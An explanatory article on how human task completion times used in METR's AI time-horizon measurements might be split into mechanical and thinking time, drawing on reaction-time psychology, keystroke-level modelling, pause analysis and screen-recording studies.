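# Separating mechanical and thinking time in human task times used to measure AI

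## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

Human completion time is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task successfully. AI researchers use it to rate how hard a task is for an AI system. A four-hour programming task counts as harder than a four-minute one, and a system that can handle four-hour tasks counts as more capable than one that cannot. The practice is prominent mostly because of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which times skilled people on software tasks and then runs AI systems on the same tasks.

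Task time here means the total clock time a person takes from starting a task to succeeding at it, including time spent reading the instructions, typing, looking things up, waiting for programs to finish, and thinking. AI systems do some of these things much faster than people do, but not others. A task that takes an hour has a task time of one hour whether the person spends fifty minutes of it thinking or five.

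### Why METR chose time

The problems in an ordinary benchmark tend to come from one field and to be about equally hard, so AI systems start with low scores, improve for a while and then reach the maximum. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) that anyone who wanted to follow AI over many years therefore had to compare an easy benchmark from 2017 with a hard one from 2025 by feel. Human completion time puts both on one scale, since the language tests of the 2010s take people a few seconds per question and a difficult engineering job takes them hours. Non-specialists can also understand it without explanation.

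Completion time captures a different kind of difficulty from most tests. Benchmark designers usually raise difficulty by choosing problems that fewer people can solve. AI systems now answer olympiad mathematics and doctoral-level science questions, but in Rein's account they often fail at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore wanted to take expertise out of the measure, so it times people who already have the relevant skills. The intuition, which Rein conceded is "mushy", is that their time then reflects the number of actions the task requires. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, bases this intuition on the observation that AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a command line) often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

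Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried that this hides real differences in difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a separable differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. But the time a task takes can also be out of proportion to the number of actions, for reasons unrelated to expertise. Someone waiting for a program to finish spends time without acting, and someone stuck on a hard inference may think for half an hour and then type one line.

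### The tasks and their times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human completion time to measure the difficulty of 170 tasks from three sets.

- **HCAST** (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from one minute to 30 hours. One of the shortest asks for a simple fact from Wikipedia. A 56-minute task gives the person example files and asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, with the conversion rules left for the person to infer.
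- **RE-Bench** (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven open-ended machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one of them the person receives a language model with its embeddings, the numbers that represent words, in scrambled order and has to restore as much of its performance as possible.
- **SWAA** (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single-step tasks that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these because even the easiest HCAST tasks were beyond GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the chart could not otherwise have reached back to 2019.

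METR calls the people it times baseliners. The HCAST baseliners were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR staff did the SWAA tasks, under a stricter timing convention. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, across the three task sets.

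METR combines several attempts at a task into one time by discarding the failures and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one baseliner needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task time is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75. The geometric mean suits the data because completion times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few people take much longer than the rest, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI success better. In a later clarification by one of the paper's main authors, METR estimated that switching to the arithmetic mean would change the results by about 25%. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the task time at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

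Dropping failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and on the longer tasks more than half the attempts often failed. Some tasks have no usable human time. Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite use an expert's value instead of a measured time. Often, then, there is no clean recorded attempt to divide into mechanical and thinking time.

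### From task times to a time horizon

An AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a success curve, which gives the system's chance of success at each task time:

p = sigmoid(b × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task time, and h and b are numbers that METR estimates separately for each system. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the sigmoid of zero is one half, so h is the task time at which the system should succeed half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

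If b is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A hypothetical system with a two-hour horizon would then have a predicted 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between about 0.8 and 1. For the hypothetical system, the same curve predicts 99% success on tasks that take just over a minute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a similar extrapolation for the systems of early 2025, but METR thinks nobody can measure horizons at that level of reliability without a much larger set of tasks.

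A horizon is a rating of task difficulty in human hours, not the length of time an AI system can keep running. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes several times faster than a person does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they need to look up less. Many also write code faster.

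*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's current estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

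METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models that remain weaker on work that calls for judgment. The only figure in circulation for the time horizon itself is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

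Even METR's own time horizons are imprecise, partly because the human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated how this uncertainty affects the horizons. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual baseliners would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so errors of this kind affect the estimated growth rate much less than the horizons themselves.

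### How well task time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their AI systems on each task and compared these averages with the logarithm of human completion time. A straight line fits the data well across the whole range of tasks, from seconds to many hours. The R², the share of the variation in success that the line accounts for, is 0.83 in their figure and about 0.80 in their text.

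Some of that strength comes from the wide range of task lengths. Every system METR tested from GPT-4 onwards that attempted the SWAA tasks got at least 97% of them right, and success rates drop abruptly between those tasks and the HCAST tasks that take humans a minute or more. Almost any measure of a task's size would separate choosing a filename from a day of research engineering. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises in the middle of the scale, between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises almost steadily elsewhere.

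Kwa and colleagues write that tasks with the same human time "vary widely in difficulty for models". METR reports, for example, that when GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A point near 50% on a success curve can therefore be an average of tasks the system nearly always solves and tasks it never solves.

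One issue in METR's own code repository asked for a missing folder in a data pipeline, and another asked for simple comments in ten Python files. The repository's maintainers needed about five minutes for each, while outside contractors who had never seen the code needed 81 and 93 minutes. Although people in each group took similar times on the two issues, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the folder and zero on the comments. Each average rests on fewer than ten runs, but the results still fit poorly with the idea that AI systems find mechanical work easy, because the comments look like the more mechanical job.

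### The parts of a task time

In one HCAST task, the baseliner has to find and fix a bug in the input files for oxDNA, a program that simulates the movement of molecules. The task takes nine minutes. The table uses made-up figures to show one way those minutes might divide.

| What the baseliner does | Minutes | Part of task time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the instructions and works out how to submit | 1.5 | Mechanical and thinking |
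| Reads through the input files | 1.5 | Mechanical and thinking |
| Searches the documentation for a setting | 1.5 | Mechanical |
| Runs the simulation and waits for it to fail | 1.5 | Mechanical (waiting) |
| Works out which setting causes the failure | 2 | Thinking |
| Types the correction and submits | 1 | Mechanical |

Mechanical time is the part of task time spent reading, typing, navigating, looking things up and waiting. Thinking time is the part spent deciding, planning, diagnosing and inferring, and the thinking share is thinking time divided by task time. Time counts as waiting only when the person can do nothing useful until a program, test, training run or colleague responds. If someone works through a bug in their head while a simulation runs, that counts as thinking time, even though they appear to be waiting.

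Orientation time is the time a person spends understanding the instructions and unfamiliar material before useful work can start. It covers the first two rows of the table and includes both mechanical time, spent reading, and thinking time. It probably accounts for much of the gap between METR's maintainers and its contractors, and METR staff who watched recordings of baseliners found that it takes up a good part of short tasks.

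Reading code is the hardest activity to classify as mechanical or thinking time. Moving the eyes over the lines is mechanical, but a programmer reading a function is also inferring what it would do to its inputs, and nothing visible marks the change from one to the other. The thinking share of the oxDNA task is 2 minutes in 9 (22%) if all the reading in the table counts as mechanical, but 5 in 9 (56%) if reading the instructions and input files counts as thinking. Typing and searching raise the same problem to a lesser degree, since people decide what to write while they write it and have to think of what to search for.

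### Two questions about the mixture

One hour-long task might consist of renaming a setting in dozens of files and waiting for slow tests, with only five minutes of thinking, while another might consist mostly of finding out why a training run has gone wrong. METR's formula gives an AI system the same chance of success on both. If the share of time spent thinking varies randomly from task to task, this mostly adds scatter. If the share changes systematically with task length, a doubling of task time represents a different increase in difficulty for short tasks than for long ones, which distorts the time horizons.

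Thinking time might also predict AI failure better than total time does. This could be tested by replacing t in the formula with thinking time and checking whether the curve fits new tasks more closely. The fit should improve if AI systems fail mainly at the points where a person has to stop and think. But if they fail mainly by losing track of the task during long runs of individually easy steps, which is close to METR's original intuition, the fit should not improve, because mechanical time adds to the difficulty too. The test requires separate thinking and mechanical times for each task, and METR's ratings are single totals.

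## Methods for splitting task time into parts

Splitting a task time into parts requires extra information, such as the time for a second task, a log of the person's actions, or a recording that someone can label. Psychologists developed the basic methods on tasks that last about a second, where it is easier to see which assumptions can fail.

### Subtracting one task from another

In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders and his student De Jaager timed people on three small tasks. Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* credits Donders with the first attempt to measure the component processes of a task, at a time when many scientists assumed that mental operations took no time. In the simple task, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on. In the go/no-go task, the person presses for a green light but not for a red one. In the choice task, the person presses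 a left-hand button for green and a right-hand button for red.

Donders reasoned that each task contains one more mental step than the task before it. The table follows the breakdown in *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), but its times, in milliseconds, are made up.

| Task | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Perceive the light, move | 200 |
| Go/no-go | Perceive the light, tell the colours apart, move | 240 |
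| Choice | Perceive the light, tell the colours apart, choose a button, move | 290 |

On these figures, telling the colours apart takes 40 milliseconds and choosing a button takes 50. Perceiving the light and moving together take 200 milliseconds, and separating those two would require another task.

The subtraction works only if the steps run one after another and adding the extra step does not change the others. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, calls the second condition the assumption of pure insertion. Some experimenters after Donders found that people were faster on the choice task than on the go/no-go task, which is impossible if the choice task contains everything in the go/no-go task plus one more step. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* attributes this result to practice, because people quickly become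 expert at almost any task they repeat, and an expert's time is not comparable with a novice's.

Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, gives an example closer to the division between reading and acting. Eriksen, Pollack and Montague found that people start to say a one-syllable written word sooner than a three-syllable one. The longer words could take longer to read or longer to start saying. To find out which, the experimenters added a task in which people saw the word, waited briefly for a light, and only then said it. Word length made no difference in this task, so they concluded that the extra time for longer words all came from reading.

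Pachella objects that nothing in the data shows that speaking is the same process in both tasks. The processes may differ because someone who has read a word and is waiting for a light can use the wait to get ready to say the word, so the time measured after the light would not include any extra preparation for long words.

Howard Egeth and his colleagues tested pure insertion by having people judge whether letters were the same or different. Some people had a separate response for each answer, while others responded to only one answer and so did not have to choose a response. In one experiment, the two groups showed very similar patterns, but the group with no choice to make was faster. In another, with a slightly different letter task, the patterns differed sharply, as if removing the choice had changed how people looked at the letters. Pure insertion seems to hold for some tasks and fail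 for others, and Pachella sees no way to predict which.

Repeating the subtraction gives a partial check on the method. In one of Sternberg's memory tasks, people memorise a short list of digits or letters and then decide whether another item was on it. If they compare that item with each memorised item in turn, every extra item should add the same amount of time, so a graph of time against list length should be a straight line. Another check uses four tasks: a baseline, the baseline plus step B, the baseline plus step C, and the baseline plus both. B should add the same amount of time whether or not C is present.

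Subtraction is attractive for computer tasks because it requires only a clock, but the difference between two times may not isolate thinking time. Suppose one group needs 40 minutes to find and fix a bug, while a second group, told which line is wrong and what to change, needs 12. The 28-minute difference includes diagnosis, but it also includes most of the reading and searching, so much of it may be mechanical. The second group may also have spent longer on the edit and the tests than the first group did, because they never learned how the code works.

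### Making one step harder

Sternberg proposed a different approach, the additive-factors method, in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The experimenter keeps every step in place and changes how long some of them take. Suppose blurring a digit slows only the step of recognising it, and a longer list slows only the step of searching memory. If blurring adds 30 milliseconds and the longer list adds 80, doing both should add 110. If both changes affect the same step, the combined delay will usually be more or less than the sum, which statisticians call an interaction.

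Sternberg varied four factors in the memory task: whether the digit was clear or degraded, how many digits the person had memorised, whether the correct answer was yes or no, and how often it was yes. Five of the six pairs of factors had additive effects. He did not test the sixth pair directly but argued that those two factors were also independent. He concluded that people go through four stages, in which they encode the digit, compare it with the list, choose a response and carry it out. The additive pattern supports the number of stages, but their names and order come from Sternberg's reasoning about what each factor was likely to affect.

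The method can show which part of a task is impaired, which comparing different tasks may not. For example, sleepy people do worse on a wide range of tasks, from which Dinges and Kribbs inferred that sleepiness impairs all cognitive functioning. But when Sternberg looked at the stages within one task, lack of sleep appeared to slow the identification of the stimulus and not the choice of response. If every task involves perception, a purely perceptual impairment would explain both results. Similarly, nearly every computer task involves reading, so a slow reader would look slow at nearly all of them.

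The method does not give the length of any stage, which seriously limits its use for splitting task time. If blurring adds 30 milliseconds to recognition, recognition itself might take 50 milliseconds or 150. In *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016) estimate the number and length of the stages from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. They applied this to associative recognition, a laboratory memory task that is very different from an afternoon of debugging.

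Additive effects are also weaker evidence of separate stages than they first appear. To show that two effects add, a researcher has to show that their interaction is zero, and Pachella notes that few reaction-time experiments are precise enough for this. Task times for software work are far noisier, since one baseliner can take several times as long as another. Sternberg, who invented the method, accepts in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013) that additivity supports separate successive stages without proving them. He points out that the rival models developed up to then still contain distinct processes, though these don't always run in sequence.

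Whether the steps run in sequence matters a great deal for computer work, because people can think while a program runs. In the made-up example below, fixing a bug requires 3 or 6 minutes of thought, 4 or 8 minutes of running tests, and 5 minutes of other work. The total time depends on whether the programmer thinks after the tests or during them.

| Bug and tests | Total if thinking follows the tests | Total if thinking happens during the tests |
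|---|---|---|
| Plain bug, fast tests | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Subtle bug, fast tests | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Plain bug, slow tests | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Subtle bug, slow tests | 19 minutes | 13 minutes |

When the steps run in sequence, the subtle bug always adds 3 minutes. When they overlap, it adds 2 minutes with fast tests and nothing with slow ones, because the programmer finishes thinking before the slow tests finish running. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extends Sternberg's method to overlapping processes like these. Researchers can use the pattern of interactions to partly work out which processes overlap and to set upper or lower bounds on how long they take. They don't need to observe the programmer's thinking directly, but they do need to time many people on several versions of every task.

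Subtraction and additive factors also require that people work with the same care in every condition. Pachella reports that even experienced participants in reaction-time experiments make errors on two or three per cent of trials, most likely because they push their speed until they start to make mistakes. If they push harder in one condition than in another, part of the difference in time reflects how careful they were. METR's bonuses for fast times put baseliners under a similar pressure. A baseliner who skips a final check saves both reading and thinking time, which looks the same as greater skill in the recorded time.

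### Adding up standard times

The keystroke-level model, introduced by Card, Moran and Newell (1980) in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, predicts how long an expert will take to do a given task on a given computer system. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, explains that the analyst lists every small action the task requires and adds up their known times. The system does not have to exist yet, as long as its design is detailed enough to determine the actions.

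The actions are called operators. Syntagm's *Keystroke Level Model Calculator* gives these standard times for all of them except drawing:

| Operator | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| K | Press a key or mouse button | 0.2 seconds |
| P | Point at something with the mouse | 1.1 seconds |
| H | Move the hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 seconds |
| D | Draw lines with the mouse | Depends on the drawing |
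| M | Prepare mentally | 1.35 seconds |
| R | Wait for the system to respond | Measured for each system |

A keystroke time of 0.2 seconds corresponds to typing 60 five-character words a minute. Slower typists need a larger value.

Suppose that someone wants to replace one five-letter word with another in a text editor, and starts with both hands on the keyboard. The steps are:

1. Move a hand to the mouse (H, 0.4 seconds).
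2. Prepare to select the word (M, 1.35 seconds).
3. Point at the word (P, 1.1 seconds).
4. Double-click to select it (two K, 0.4 seconds).
5. Move the hand back to the keyboard (H, 0.4 seconds).
6. Prepare to type the new word (M, 1.35 seconds).
7. Type five letters (five K, 1.0 second).

Mental preparation takes 2.7 of the total 6.0 seconds, or 45%. System response time is zero because the editor responds immediately.

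Step 6 is debatable. In Syntagm's simplified version of the rules, an M goes before every action that the user has not fully anticipated. If the person chose the new word before reaching for the mouse, typing it needs no further preparation. The total then falls to 4.65 seconds, and the mental share to 29%. The analyst's decision to include or omit this one M changes the mental share by 16 percentage points, even though the visible actions are the same.

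Olson and Olson conclude in *The Growth of Cognitive Modeling in Human-Computer Interaction Since GOMS* that later research confirmed the basic standard times and added new ones for other activities. This is good evidence for the mechanical operators, which describe hand movements that hardly vary from task to task. It is much weaker evidence for using M to measure thinking in general, because M stands for the brief hesitation before a familiar action.

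The model covers only routine work by skilled users because the analyst has to write down the sequence of actions in advance. Someone diagnosing a failed training run chooses each step based on the result of the last, so the analyst can't write the sequence beforehand. The fixed 1.35 seconds for each mental operator (M) also doesn't suit hard thinking. Twenty minutes of working out why a program fails would need almost 900 consecutive Ms, and the analyst could only get that number by already knowing that the thinking took twenty minutes.

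The mechanical operators are still useful for analysing completed work. If a log of an hour-long attempt contains 3,000 key presses and clicks, 200 mouse movements to a target and 150 switches between keyboard and mouse, their standard times add up to 14 minutes and 40 seconds. This is a reasonable estimate of how long the person spent using the keyboard and mouse. The person spent the other 45 minutes reading, waiting and thinking, in unknown proportions.

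The basic model also treats all actions as happening one at a time. Lecture notes from Michigan Tech describe it as the simplest of the GOMS models, a family named after goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Bonnie John later developed CPM-GOMS, a member of the family that drops this restriction and can represent a person deciding on the next step while their hand is still moving. The analyst has to specify which actions overlap, so the overlap is an input to the model.

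### Keystrokes and pauses

A keystroke log records every key press and its time. In pause analysis, researchers treat the longer gaps between key presses as signs of thinking. In programming, the log can also record when the person starts a program and when it finishes, so that researchers don't automatically count a long gap while tests run as thinking.

The share of time counted as pauses depends on the cut-off, which is how long a gap must be to count as a pause. Suppose that a ten-minute log contains 60 gaps of 1.5 seconds, 12 gaps of 5 seconds and 3 gaps of 40 seconds, and the rest is continuous typing. With a cut-off of one second, the pauses add up to 270 seconds, or 45% of the time. The share falls to 30% with a cut-off of two seconds and 20% with a cut-off of ten. A low cut-off counts hesitations over spelling and searches for an awkward key as pauses, while a high one misses most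 quick decisions.

The most developed work on splitting task time comes from research on post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine-translated text. In 2001 Hans Krings divided post-editing effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the translator spends. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the mental processing needed to correct an error. In his account, technical and cognitive effort together produce temporal effort, much as mechanical and thinking time together make up task time.

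The correspondence is loose because researchers measure the three kinds of effort in different units. According to Moorkens, in *Eye tracking as a measure of cognitive effort for post-editing*, they often express temporal effort in words per second and technical effort as the number of edits. For cognitive effort they use pauses, eye tracking or think-aloud protocols, in which translators say what they are thinking as they work. A researcher can't subtract a number of edits from a number of seconds, but could convert keystrokes into seconds with the keystroke-level model. The time left after subtracting those seconds would include reading as well as thinking.

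Counting edits can also misrepresent how serious an error is. If a machine translation leaves out the word "not", the translator can fix it with four keystrokes, but may have to read the original sentence several times to notice that the meaning is reversed. Correcting a name misspelled the same way in ten places needs far more typing and almost no thought, even if the translator spends 30 seconds in total on each of the two problems.

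The simplest pause measure is the pause ratio, the total time spent pausing in a segment of text divided by the total time spent on the segment. Sharon O'Brien reported in 2006 that it had no significant relationship with how demanding the segment was. Maarit Koponen and colleagues had more success with total time in 2012. They sorted machine translation errors by how much mental work correcting them should take, and found evidence that post-editing time reflects cognitive effort as well as the amount of typing.

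The two studies used different material, so their results don't allow a direct comparison between pauses and total time. They still give reason to doubt that a measure that separates thinking from typing is automatically better than total time. The ratio of pause time to total time loses some of the information that makes total time useful. If a harder error doubles both the pausing and the typing, the ratio stays the same while the total doubles.

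The pause ratio also doesn't depend on how a translator divides up the pausing. Someone who works on a 20-word segment for a minute and pauses for half of it has a ratio of 0.5, whether they stop once for 30 seconds or thirty times for one second each. The pause-word ratio, which is the number of pauses divided by the number of words, is 0.05 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Lacruz, Carl and Yamada treat pause-word ratios as indicators of cognitive effort, and refine them by counting only pauses within a given range of lengths instead of all those above a cut-off. This lets them study short pauses, in which translators seem to be monitoring their work, separately from other pauses.

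A pause-word ratio indicates effort but is not measured in minutes. It might help predict which tasks are mentally demanding, but it cannot replace total time in METR's formula unless someone finds a way to put tasks with no natural word count on the same scale.

### Labelled recordings and eye tracking

A screen recording captures reading, searching and waiting, which leave little trace in a keystroke log. Someone watches the recording, labels each stretch by activity, such as reading code, editing, searching the web or waiting for a test, and adds up the time for each label. Software can assign some of the labels from window titles and mouse movements, but it cannot easily distinguish studying an error message from thinking about something else while the message is on the screen.

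Two people who label the same recording will sometimes disagree. Researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each divide 100 short stretches of a recording into thinking and mechanical work. Both label 30 stretches as thinking and 45 as mechanical. Only the first labels another 10 as thinking, and only the second labels the remaining 15 as thinking. Observed agreement is therefore 75%. The first labeller uses the thinking label 40% of the time and the second 45%, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 51% of the time. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

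The two labellers put the thinking share at 40% and 45% even though they disagree on a quarter of the recording, because their errors largely cancel out in the totals. A study that reports only total minutes per activity can therefore make its labels look more reliable than they are. High agreement does not show that the labels are correct either, because two labellers who share a rule such as "a still screen means thinking" will agree even when the person is waiting for a download.

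Eye tracking adds a record of where the person is looking. The tracker divides gaze into fixations, during which the eyes rest on one spot, and the jumps between them. If a programmer stops typing for 20 seconds, the tracker can show whether the programmer was rereading a function, going back and forth between the function and an error message, or staring at a progress bar. Post-editing researchers treat long or repeated fixations on part of a sentence as signs that it is causing trouble.

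The weakness of eye tracking is that it assumes people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. This is plausible for someone moving steadily through a paragraph, but much less so for someone who has looked at the same bracket for fifteen seconds. Think-aloud protocols show more directly what people are thinking, but speaking takes time and can change how people work, which is a problem when measuring task time.

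### Minutes that belong to two parts

All of these methods have the same difficulty, which is that people think while they read, type and wait. Better recording equipment does not remove it.

Deciding and moving can overlap even in experiments designed to separate them. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at Berkeley, built a box with a home button surrounded by other buttons, each with a small light. The person holds down the home button until a light comes on, then lets go and presses the button next to that light. The time from the light to the release was meant to measure deciding, and the time from the release to the final press was meant to measure moving. But people can let go before they have decided which button to press, and finish deciding while their hand is moving.

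There is far more room for this in an hour-long task. The figures in the next table are made up and rest on the unrealistic assumption that someone knows exactly when the person was thinking.

| Activity | Minutes | Minutes that also involve thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, with no other activity | 10 | – |
| Reading code and documentation | 22 | 14 |
| Typing and navigating | 16 | 6 |
| Tests running | 12 | 5 |
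| Total | 60 | 25 |

If the 25 overlapping minutes count as mechanical, thinking takes up 10 of the 60 minutes, or 17%. If they count as thinking, thinking takes up 35 minutes, or 58%. Splitting them equally gives 38%. Counting them as both gives 50 minutes of mechanical work and 35 of thinking, which add up to 85 minutes for a 60-minute task.

The 5 minutes of thought during the tests count as thinking time under the definition of waiting time, so the lowest defensible thinking share rises to 25%. There is no comparable rule for the 20 minutes the person spent thinking while reading or typing.

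Another method, which gives yet another answer, is to estimate how much time would be saved if each part took no time. Suppose the thinking would take just as long without the mechanical work. If all reading, typing and waiting became instantaneous, the person would still need 35 minutes to think, saving 25 minutes. If the person instead knew every answer in advance but still had to do all the mechanical work, the task would take 50 minutes, saving 10. The two savings add up to only 35 of the 60 minutes, because removing one activity saves no time while the person is doing both at once.

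Applying one rule to every task would make the thinking shares wrong by similar amounts, and so preserve the ranking of tasks, only if the amount of overlap is similar from task to task. A second hour-long task might have 20 minutes of thinking on its own and only 5 minutes of overlap. Its thinking share is 33% if overlapping minutes count as mechanical and 42% if they count as thinking. The task in the table has shares of 17% and 58% under the same two rules, so two researchers with perfect recordings of both tasks could disagree about which one needs more thought if they used different rules.

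## Where the time goes in computer work

METR has recorded the screens of skilled people at work, including contractors attempting benchmark tasks they had never seen and open-source developers fixing bugs and adding features in software they had worked on for years. The recordings show that orientation can take up much of a task, but they are less useful for estimating thinking time.

### Benchmark tasks

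Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding, which redirects network traffic. Both figures are high, given that METR designed the tasks to need little background knowledge and paid bonuses for speed.

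The two figures may overlap, so their sum could exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues also don't make clear whether the figure for reminding covers only the short tasks or all 50 recordings.

Reading the instructions once can't account for most of the orientation time. The written instructions for HCAST tasks run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. At 240 words a minute, 300 words take 75 seconds, whereas orientation at 25–75% of a ten-minute task takes two and a half to seven and a half minutes. The rest presumably goes on rereading, opening the files the instructions mention, and working out what a correct answer looks like, which involves some thinking. The time spent working out how to submit, however, depends on METR's testing platform and has little to do with how hard the task is.

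Kwa and colleagues regard reading the instructions as a roughly fixed overhead. Four minutes of reading would be half of an eight-minute task but 5% of an 80-minute one. The share of time spent recalling how to do things may not shrink as much, since longer tasks tend to involve more tools and techniques.

For its shortest tasks, the SWAA tasks, METR started the timer after the person had read the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer, so the time covers only reading and answering the question. METR's usual setup adds seconds to tens of seconds of overhead, which would make up most of the measured time on a two-second task. A 20-second SWAA time therefore includes very little orientation, while a two-minute HCAST time may include a lot.

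Fifty recordings is a small sample, equal to about 9% of the 558 attempts METR collected on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues don't report how they chose the recordings, how many showed short tasks, or whether two people would have annotated them the same way. The evidence is enough to show that orientation is a large part of some short tasks, but it is too coarse for correcting individual task times, because removing 25% of a ten-minute task leaves 7.5 minutes and removing 75% leaves 2.5.

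### Developers working on their own code

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers had worked on the software involved for an average of five years. Nearly all the tasks were randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their times by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. They could still use search engines when AI was forbidden, so that condition is reasonably close to ordinary unaided work.

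METR had people with programming experience label 128 screen recordings, totalling 143 hours, at a resolution of about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings that showed cheating, had technical faults for more than 10% of their length, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. That left 84 hours across 74 recordings, 30 of which showed work without AI.

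Developers with AI spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information than developers without AI did. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent somewhat more of their time idle.

The categories describe what a labeller can see, and most combine mechanical and thinking time. The table shows how some of the 27 detailed labels relate to the parts of task time.

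| Label | What the labeller sees | Part of task time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Mostly reading existing code, perhaps while navigating | Mechanical and thinking |
| Writing code | Mostly editing, with some reading | Mechanical and thinking |
| Running tests | Running tests and looking at the results | Mechanical and thinking |
| Compiling | Waiting for code to compile | Waiting, unless the developer is thinking |
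| Thinking | At the computer, apparently deciding what to do next | Thinking |
| Paused | Apparently away from the computer | Neither |

The "thinking" label applies only when a person stops all other activity to think. If a developer finds a bug by studying the code for 20 minutes, those 20 minutes are labelled "reading code". The labelling instructions list "thinking" under miscellaneous activities, next to watching a video and stepping away from the computer. If the broad categories follow the same grouping, they count silent thinking and idle time in the same total.

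The rule for separating reading from writing also affects the shares. A stretch counts as writing if the developer is writing for more than half of it, and reading gets its own label only when it lasts more than about 30 seconds. If a developer alternates between 20 seconds of reading and 25 seconds of typing for nine minutes, all nine minutes count as writing, even though the developer spent four of them reading. Developers normally switch quickly between reading and typing when they edit existing code, so the labels probably understate reading time.

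The sample over-represents short tasks, because METR labelled the shorter recordings first. The 128 recordings average 67 minutes, compared with two hours for all the tasks in the trial. METR had also asked the developers to split up larger pieces of work, so the tasks were smaller than usual for them. Longer tasks might involve more design and diagnosis, or more waiting for tests.

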